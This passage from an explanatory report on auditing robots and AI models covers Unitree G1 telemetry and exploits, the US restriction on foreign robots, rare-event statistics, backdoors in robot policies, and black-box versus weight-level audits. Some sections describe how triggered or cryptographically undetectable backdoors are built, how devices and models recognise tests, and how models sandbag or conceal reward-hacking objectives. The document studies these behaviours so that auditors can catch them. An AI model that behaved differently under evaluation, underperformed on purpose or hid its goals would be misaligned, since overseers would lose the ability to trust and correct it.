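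The limit also doesn't apply to the robot's other connections. The G1's chat program had its own link to a different server, and according to the companion brief, this link could carry transcripts of conversations. A cloud chat service needs to receive the user's words in some form. The published messages come from the telemetry link, so they don't show what the chat program sends. To find out, an auditor could record the chat program's messages while talking to the robot and again while talking to someone else in the room.

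The limit also applies only to the ten minutes recorded, about 0.7% of a day. CIIRC notes that the public evidence rests mainly on the two 2025 papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. Both papers describe the same ten-minute recording, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Were the servers in China?

The full report locates both telemetry servers in China, and much of its legal argument depends on this. Mayoral-Vilches argues that Chinese law could require Unitree to give the data to the authorities. But he doesn't explain how he located the servers, and an IP address alone doesn't reliably show where a server is.

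The robot's settings give a reason for doubt, because they list one telemetry server for China and a different default server with "global" in its name. Alias Robotics is based in Spain, so its G1 would presumably have used the default. The report does not specify which of the two names led to the servers it recorded. A server with "global" in its name could still be in China, but the name makes evidence of its location more important.

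Unitree has suggested otherwise. In 2025, the company said that the servers it uses to update robots sold overseas are not in mainland China, according to TechBullion, but it was talking about the Go1, an older robot dog. A year later, Unitree stressed that its robot data stays in the US, as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) reports. Robots in Life, however, reports that the company stores data in China, citing Unitree's privacy policy.

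These statements could all be true if they refer to different robots, dates or kinds of data. An auditor in Europe or the US could rule out that a given server is in China if it replied within a few milliseconds. But no measurement at the robot can confirm that data stays in the US, because that would require showing that Unitree's servers don't send it elsewhere.

### Unitree's replies and fixes

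Researchers had already described CloudSail, the Go1's remote-access service, as a backdoor in April 2025. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained a key for a service run by another company, and that its humanoids and newer robot dogs were unaffected. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called CloudSail an "intentional" breach of national security. The service's existence doesn't show intent, since a company might also install one for customer support.

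On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed that someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid, and that one infected robot could infect others. They had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes for "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and would send them to robots soon. It also promised to manage permissions better, according to Taibo's *Yushu Technology responds to robot security vulnerabilities* (2025), which uses the company's Chinese name. "Network-related issues" may refer to the telemetry, but owners could not tell from that phrase whether the five-minute reports would stop.

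HumanoidGuide reports that Unitree has disputed Alias Robotics' account and denies collecting private data without authorisation. That denial could be truthful if Unitree regards battery levels and joint positions as ordinary diagnostics, though an owner who never agreed to send them might consider them private. No independent full audit has settled the dispute.

A year after the Alias audit, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two new ways to take full control of a G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the basic G1. One started over Bluetooth and depended partly on Unitree's cloud service, which did not check whether a person requesting access to a robot owned it. Laflamme showed that one robot could attack another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

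This time Unitree cooperated. It fixed the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme described the collaboration as close to ideal.

The cloud fix blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but the flaws inside the robot are harder to repair. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) came out in late August, nobody had verified which version, if any, fixed the flaws, so owners couldn't be sure that the latest update was enough.

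Unitree's encryption of firmware updates also has a known weakness, which NIST, the US standards agency, lists as *CVE-2026-1442*. The weakness affected the company's whole product range at the time.

Laflamme warned that someone who took over a G1 could spy on people through its cameras and microphones. This is good evidence of what an attacker could do, but it doesn't confirm or contradict the findings about what Unitree itself collects, so the best public evidence of that is still ten minutes of data from 2025.

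### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of these devices can't get the authorisation required to import, market or sell them in the US. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised. The restriction doesn't affect federal government purchases.

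The rule covers many robots besides humanoids. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a legal analysis, it applies to robots that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. The robots must also have a sensor, controlling software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. The rule can cover robot vacuums and lawnmowers, but not cars, drones or fixed industrial arms.

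The connection requirement concerns how much data the robot's connection can carry rather than how much the robot sends. The threshold is 80 times the average rate at which the G1 sent data to its main server.

The FCC did not investigate the robots itself. By law, it has to follow the security agencies' determination, which gives two reasons for the restriction. One is that the US depends on foreign supply chains, which is true whether or not the robots transmit any data. The other is cybersecurity, where the determination again describes what could happen. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quotes the determination's warning that robots collect data that "could be leveraged by malign actors" to watch Americans.

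The determination does cite real incidents. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists three of them:

- a flaw, discovered in early 2026, that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including cameras, microphones and maps of homes
- the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots from September 2025
- the suspected backdoor in robot dogs from April 2025.

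All three show that someone could get into a robot, and in the first case someone did, but none of them measures what a maker collected. Alias Robotics' recording of the G1, which is not among the three, does. It also reached the public debate, since an industry figure in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) cited data going to China as a concern.

The legal test is origin. The FCC notes that the new equipment is "identified by place of production, not by entity", so HumanoidGuide is wrong to report, citing another outlet, that the FCC listed Unitree by name. The Pentagon did name the company, on a separate list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military. In May 2025, four months before the Alias audit, members of the House committee on China wrote to the FCC and two departments asking them to examine Unitree over such links (House Select Committee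 on the CCP, 2025).

The restriction does not apply to a robot if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A German company's robot that has ordinary Wi-Fi but sends nothing to its maker would need an exemption, whereas a robot built in Ohio with 70% American components would not need one even if it uploaded every conversation it recorded.

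A government worried about a future conflict might reasonably judge a robot by its origin, because whoever controls the robot can change what it does with an update.

But the place of production is a rather poor guide to who controls a robot. Sidley points out that the test doesn't cover where a company designed the robot. An American-made robot could also run software and receive updates from any country. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles seems to address control more directly, because it is based on whether a vehicle has links to China or Russia.

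Foreign makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. According to The Verge, as summarised by The Decoder, the application covers where the robot and its software come from, who owns the company, and how much the company will invest and hire in the US, but it includes no security questions. The form doesn't require an outside audit, though a good one might still help an applicant because the department can decide as it likes.

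The restriction could also have made existing robots less secure. Under the FCC's ordinary rules, a listed robot can't receive even a security patch, including if the FCC authorised the model earlier. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to US consumers. Without the waiver, American owners of a G1 might have had no lawful way to get a firmware fix for the flaws that Laflamme published a month later.

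## Rare and triggered behaviour

Ten minutes of data from one G1 reveal little about what the robot does in a year. A longer recording would help less than one might expect, because most claims that a device doesn't do something concern behaviour that is rare or depends on a particular condition. An auditor can watch a device for years without seeing such behaviour.

### What a clean record rules out

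Suppose a robot vacuum has the same chance p of uploading a picture every day, and that one day's events don't affect another's. The chance of seeing no upload in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

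Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. If a robot vacuum uploads no pictures in thirty days, the limit is about 10% a day, so the owner can't rule out that it uploads one every ten days or so. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 days without an upload, or more than eight years. An auditor could reach the same limit by watching 100 vacuums for thirty days, if they all behave alike.

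The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

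One death during that driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, using the report's formula for imperfect records. Showing that a fleet's fatality rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same 100 cars. Testing for common events takes far less driving. About 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate of reported crashes.

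Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish that autonomous cars are safe enough before they go on sale. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) objects that their statistics leave out what engineers already know about a car. For example, some cars have a simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Such knowledge could reduce the test distance needed, but an outside auditor usually has less of it than the maker.

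### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to RAND's figure, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes that there were none and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. The company considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers in the areas it serves.

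The record is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were involved in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the areas gets much snow, so the record is little help in predicting how the cars would do on freeways or in snow.

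Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash counts come from reports that a federal regulator requires, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

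IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. An outside auditor who counts failures has the same problem with any device whose maker doesn't disclose how much people use it.

Waymo's record describes how its cars behaved over 271.3 million miles. Using it as a prediction requires assuming that they will keep behaving the same way, but Waymo keeps changing their software. Its analysis combines all the releases because each has too few miles to analyse separately. If one release drove 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Waymo relies on internal tests to decide whether each release is ready.

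A new release probably shares most of its code with the previous one, so discarding the older miles completely would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to give old evidence partial weight. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

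That example keeps the software fixed, and updates are left to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a related method that can also cover a new version of a vehicle. In both methods, the credit depends on how confident the assessor is about the effect of the change. An outsider who doesn't know what an update changed would find it hard to justify 90% confidence.

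### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that every trial gives the failure a fair chance to occur. Suppose an auditor watches 1,000 vacuums throughout June and sees no uploads. That is 30,000 days of observation, so the rule gives an upper limit of one upload per 10,000 days. But if the firmware contains an instruction to start uploading on 1 January, all 1,000 vacuums will start that day. Watching more vacuums in June would provide no evidence about this trigger.

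### Backdoors in robot policies

A trigger doesn't have to be a line of code that an auditor could find in the firmware. Someone who controls a policy's training can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. *BadVLA* (2025) describes one for OpenVLA, a publicly available vision-language-action model, and tests it on four sets of simulated tasks. The triggers were a block of pixels added to the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. Averaged over the four sets, the policy completed its tasks at the following rates:

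| Trigger | Original policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.0% | 1.3% |

An auditor who never put a red mug on the table would see a policy that works about as well as the original. They would need more than 3,000 runs of each policy to reliably detect a difference as small as the one in the first row, and they would seldom have an unmodified copy for comparison.

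The backdoor also survived further training. After the researchers retrained the policy on a different set of tasks, the attack success rate was still between 71% and 100%. This rate combines failure with the trigger and normal performance without it. A robot maker that builds on someone else's model could therefore unknowingly sell a backdoored robot.

BadVLA only makes the robot fail. According to *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, earlier backdoors mainly made robots fail or perform a fixed action, such as opening the gripper. More recent backdoors can make a robot do a different task. In a demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a robot was supposed to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant was in view, it instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

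Results on physical robots are less uniform than in simulation. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports 80 triggered runs on a robot arm, 20 for each of four tasks. The trigger disrupted the instructed task in 72 runs (90%), and the arm completed the attacker's chosen movement in 46 (57.5%). Without the trigger, the arm completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 runs (60%). Such frequent failures in normal use could make a backdoor harder to notice, because an owner might mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary one.

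*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common workplace objects as triggers, which made the arms drop parts while lifting them. In the best cases, the backdoor worked in all 10 triggered runs, and the arm completed all 10 normal ones. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is a slight change in the robot's starting position, so searching the room for a suspicious object would not reveal it.

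As Gong and colleagues point out, these attacks usually require access to the model's weights and control over its training. That rules out most criminals but not the maker, which has both. There seems to be no published case of such a backdoor in a robot on the market.

### A backdoor that testing can't find

An auditor who keeps testing might eventually try a red mug, but some triggers would stay hidden however long the testing went on. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, as a bank's model does when it approves or rejects loans. Whoever trains the model keeps a secret key, which lets them alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer they want.

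One version of the theorem concerns observers who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe this, though nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, a trainer can turn any classifier h into a backdoored version h̃ such that, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

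Here A(h) = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor after querying h. λ sets the strength of the cryptography, and ε(λ) shrinks so fast as λ grows that it is negligible in practice. The test therefore reports a backdoor almost equally often whether or not there is one. An efficient observer can't find any input on which the two models give different answers.

The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Finding a trigger by trial and error would mean forging a signature. Even an auditor who had recorded several triggered inputs could not use them to make a new one.

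This version of the backdoor is not guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who can read the weights, because they might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for that case, covering two simple kinds of network that each have a single hidden layer built from random features. Under certain assumptions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network of either kind from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to detect.

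The narrower result doesn't apply directly to a vision-language-action model, which has many layers that training adjusts repeatedly. The query-only version applies to any classifier, but a robot's camera might not reproduce the exact pixel values that a trigger depends on. The paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile. A message from the maker's server would probably carry the trigger more reliably, since it arrives exactly as sent.

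The theorem shows that such a backdoor is possible, not that any robot has one. It also means that if a maker has the skill to install one, an outside auditor cannot rule it out with any practical number of queries.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor when the trigger condition enters training only through the labels on the training examples. Training that installs such a condition has also learned it, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and reconstruct the condition.

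This is encouraging for people who have the weights and have already observed the backdoor activate many times, but an outside auditor usually has neither the weights nor those observations. The limit also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the random numbers used in training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' narrower result.

### Devices that recognise a test

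If a device recognises tests, the test itself can trigger good behaviour. The device may misbehave every day in ordinary use and behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Repeating the test then adds no information about ordinary use. A thousand clean laboratory runs would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of misbehaviour in the laboratory, but no limit on the rate in ordinary use.

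To behave differently during a test, a device needs only some reliable difference between the test and ordinary use. A home robot in a laboratory might encounter an empty room, an unfamiliar network and the same command thirty times in a row. Repeating commands helps an auditor match traffic to functions, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use in a home.

A learned policy could in principle pick up such a distinction without anyone writing a rule for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported signs that some of their language models recognise evaluations, although this evidence doesn't come from robots.

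### Varied tests and monitoring in use

Testing can still be useful, because many real triggers are ordinary conditions. According to Dragon Sector, Newag's trains failed after a long period without moving, which happens to trains in workshops anyway. Several published deliberate backdoors respond to mugs, tools and other everyday objects. BadVLA's trigger worked almost equally well wherever it appeared in the image, so an auditor wouldn't have to reproduce its exact position.

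Varied testing can find simple triggers fairly quickly. At four minutes a run, an auditor could put 50 household objects in front of a robot, one at a time, in less than three and a half hours. But if the trigger were a particular combination of three of them, trying all 19,600 combinations would take about 54 days without a break. Testing can't find a trigger that depends on a secret key.

An auditor can shorten the list by focusing on conditions the robot will encounter. Missing a condition that never arises in anyone's home does little harm, unless someone can create it deliberately.

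A robot monitored in ordinary use also has no test scene to recognise. Monitoring is more likely to catch rare behaviour when many owners take part. Suppose a trigger arises in one home in a thousand each year and always causes a robot vacuum to upload pictures. If 10,000 owners recorded their vacuums' traffic for a year, about ten recordings should include such an upload. With only ten owners, the chance of recording even one would be about 1%. The owners would still have to recognise the upload in encrypted traffic, and by then the pictures would have left the house.

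Detecting a backdoor after it has been triggered may be too late if the robot is holding a knife, so researchers are developing methods that detect backdoors while the robot is running. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors the uncertainty inside a policy and looks for a small part of the image that is causing abnormal behaviour. This method made attacks with visual triggers less successful while preserving normal performance. Like the detector in *TMT*, it needs access to the policy's internals, which an operator with the model would have but an outside auditor generally would not.

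Monitoring from outside depends on someone collecting the results. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the severity of 736 crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the comparison, calls this way of coding reports unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Household robots seem to have no comparable reporting system, so an owner who records a strange upload may have no way to learn that other owners recorded the same thing.

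## Compared with inspecting the model's weights

Some triggers would go undetected in any practical amount of outside testing, so many AI researchers argue that auditors need access to the model itself. In weight-level inspection, an auditor examines the model's parameters and its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while processing an input. The auditor can also run, probe and retrain the model.

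### What an auditor can do with the weights

An auditor with a robot policy's weights can run the policy on any image and instruction, without a robot and without the maker controlling part of the input. Feeding the policy pictures of 50 household objects and recording the first action it outputs for each would probably take minutes, while trying 50 objects in front of a real robot takes hours.

An auditor who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which make the search for failures much faster. A gradient lists how much a small change in each input number would change the output. A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 numbers. An auditor who can only query the policy would have to nudge these one at a time, which takes more than 150,000 queries for a single image. With the weights, one extra backward pass through the model gives the whole list.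 The auditor can then use it to adjust the image step by step towards a failure.

To read activations, auditors often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise something from them. The simplest kind calculates a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. If an auditor has trained the probe to detect people, a positive score indicates that the activations contain information about a person in view, even if the robot's movements don't change.

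Retraining can expose abilities that a developer has suppressed. A language model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to answer them. Training it on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its refusals, and an ability that returns after so little training was probably already there.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. Their main premises are roughly these:

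1. An AI system has far too many possible inputs to try. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out.
2. The results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying problem in place.
3. Queries reach only the whole system, so the auditor can't examine the model separately from the filters around it.
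4. Explanations obtained from outside are unreliable. When language models explain their decisions, their explanations often don't match the actual reasons.
5. An auditor with the weights can still query the model, and can also use gradients, activations and retraining.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) concludes that access to the weights allows substantially more scrutiny than querying the model alone. It also argues that auditors should have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

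Volkswagen's test detector illustrates the second premise. The first premise is also sound, but it applies to much weight-based auditing too, because a gradient search also tries a finite number of inputs. To avoid this limit, auditors would have to understand the model's computation well enough to predict its behaviour for whole classes of inputs. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

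Access to the weights could still provide better evidence that a model doesn't do something. Casper and colleagues give the example of auditing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of answers that seem fair. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. Similarly, if a robot policy's activations contained no information about whether a person in view was a child, the policy could hardly treat children differently.

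Cen and Alur instead describe black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, mainly because behaviour observed this way definitely belongs to the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. If a robot drops a knife when someone asks for a spoon, the problem clearly affects its behaviour, whereas an odd pattern in its activations might never affect a movement. Black-box tests also cost less, don't expose trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes how it trains the model.

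These positions overlap, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. It can't establish what the developers intended, for example, or whether they followed good practice. The two sides disagree more about how much additional access auditors need. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire training process, while Casper and colleagues want more access for any audit meant to be rigorous.

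Developers worry that auditors with more access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools through an interface that prevents copying, or having them work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Both arrangements need the developer's cooperation, so neither would help someone auditing from the outside.

### What auditing exercises have found

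Researchers have tested the value of different kinds of access by hiding a behaviour in a language model and asking other people, or AI agents, to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Anthropic, four teams with different access looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. So auditors can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck.

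The UK AI Security Institute got a less encouraging result when it tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

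The auditing team had the weights from the start. In the first phase, it could read activations but could not retrain the models or use gradients. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would do this badly or worse about 19% of the time. Probes for deception had pointed to a sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't rely on them.

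In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Retraining worked better than this score suggests, since a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. However, the team ran out of time to try this on the test where the second one underperformed. Retraining also sometimes improved the honest models, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that learn to sandbag on their own.

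In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of the three needed access to the weights.

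Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points, partly because noisy results distracted the agent from better ideas. But the best black-box tools also went beyond what a robot's owner can usually do. One of them forced the model to begin its answer with words the auditor had chosen, which someone can't do just by speaking to a robot.

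Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when access to a model's internals adds anything. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. If D stands for the decisions already seen, V for the model's explanation, W for the output of a tool that reads its internals, X for a new case and Y for the model's decision on it, the most that the tool can add to the best possible accuracy is

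Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D,V,X))

I is the information the tool provides about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If I = 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor already has a true explanation of the rule from the model, the tool may add nothing.

The results fit this. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other popular ones gave no reliable benefit. Makers that hide something are unlikely to explain it truthfully, so the small gain from gradients is more relevant to an audit.

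Training data may sometimes be more useful to an auditor than weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. Five ways of questioning the models never exposed this behavior unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, direct questions worked in only 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify the harmful examples, even when they made up a small share of the data. Lamerton and Roger did not test any method that needs the weights, but they note that other researchers have detected some backdoored language models with simple probes.

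Black-box auditors do far better on small models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They planted a flaw in 24 of these, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. It also wrote a simplified copy of each model. For two neural networks, the copies reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the original's predictions when GPT-6 Astra had no access to the weights, and 95.1% when it had access.

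These models had only 25 inputs, and GPT-6 Astra could query them freely. A camera image has thousands of times as many numbers, and a robot's owner can't submit them one by one. GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems besides the planted ones, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small.

Overall, the exercises support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box audits miss things, but they provide less support for the idea that inspecting the weights solves the problem. The benefit also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three tools for reading or altering a model's internals helped an auditing agent find planted racial biases, but one of them made age biases harder to find. Researchers also planted nearly all these behaviours with narrow extra training,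 and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it's unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Looking inside robot policies

Very few researchers have studied the internals of robot policies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes what it calls the first framework for interpreting and steering these models through their internal activations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) still found only "a handful of works" that study them from the inside.

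The largest study so far, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), includes more than 420,000 robot runs, nearly all simulated. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while the policy faced a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, a widely studied vision-language-action model, the simulated robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. With two other models, it did so in only 52% and 57% of episodes.

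The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real robot arm and two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. Inserted activations made the arm do the other task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 runs without them. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials, which suggests the activations represented a place rather than an object. An outside auditor could discover that a robot fails when someone moves an object, but would have trouble finding this cause.

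In the same study, probes were over 99% accurate at identifying what kind of instruction a policy had received, so the activations clearly contained that information. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 runs. An auditor who only read the activations might have wrongly concluded that the policy follows instructions. This supports Cen and Alur's view that auditors should at least test behaviour.

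Findings about one policy may not apply to another. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction, such as swapping "left" for "right", strongly affected both models, but the effects appeared in different layers. A common shortcut for locating such effects was reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, the work closest to an audit tool. MIND breaks a policy's activations into features and matches some of them to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a log can show when it closed, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the "closing next" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature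 is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

In simulation, MIND caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove, MIND's best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. It was much worse at explaining failures, naming the right one in only 3 of the 8 cases that Ahmed and colleagues could score, and in 15 of 48 simulated failures of another model, OpenVLA.

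There seems to be no published exercise in which auditors search a robot policy for a behaviour someone else has hidden. The studies above examined models available to researchers, not the policies inside commercial robots such as NEO.

### What the weights leave out

Even perfect understanding of a policy would explain only part of a robot's behaviour. Gong and colleagues describe the steps from decision to movement with three equations, here slightly simplified:

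aₜ = Π(oₜ, pₜ)

cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ)

The weights describe the policy, which chooses the robot's actions, and sometimes also the planner. Inspecting them won't reveal whether the controller limits the arm's speed or a safety program blocks a movement. When an employee operates the NEO robot remotely, the employee supplies the actions and the policy may not be involved at all.

The maker can also change how a policy behaves without changing its weights, for instance by adding hidden instructions to the owner's request. Gong and colleagues describe a method for personalising robots in which a policy follows a user's preferences only after receiving that user's secret key. The method is meant to protect privacy, but an auditor who has the weights but not the key might see only the default behaviour.

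An auditor can't learn from the weights where the robot sends its data, because other programs handle the uploads. The weights also contain no record of what the motors have done. An auditor who receives weights from the maker needs separate proof that the robot runs the same model.

The table compares the four kinds of evidence. "Yes" means the evidence can settle the question under good conditions, such as when the files are readable, and "partly" means the auditor also needs something else.

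| Question | Traffic | Firmware | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it send video last week? | Yes, if unencrypted; otherwise partly | No, only whether it could | Partly, if it logs uploads | No |
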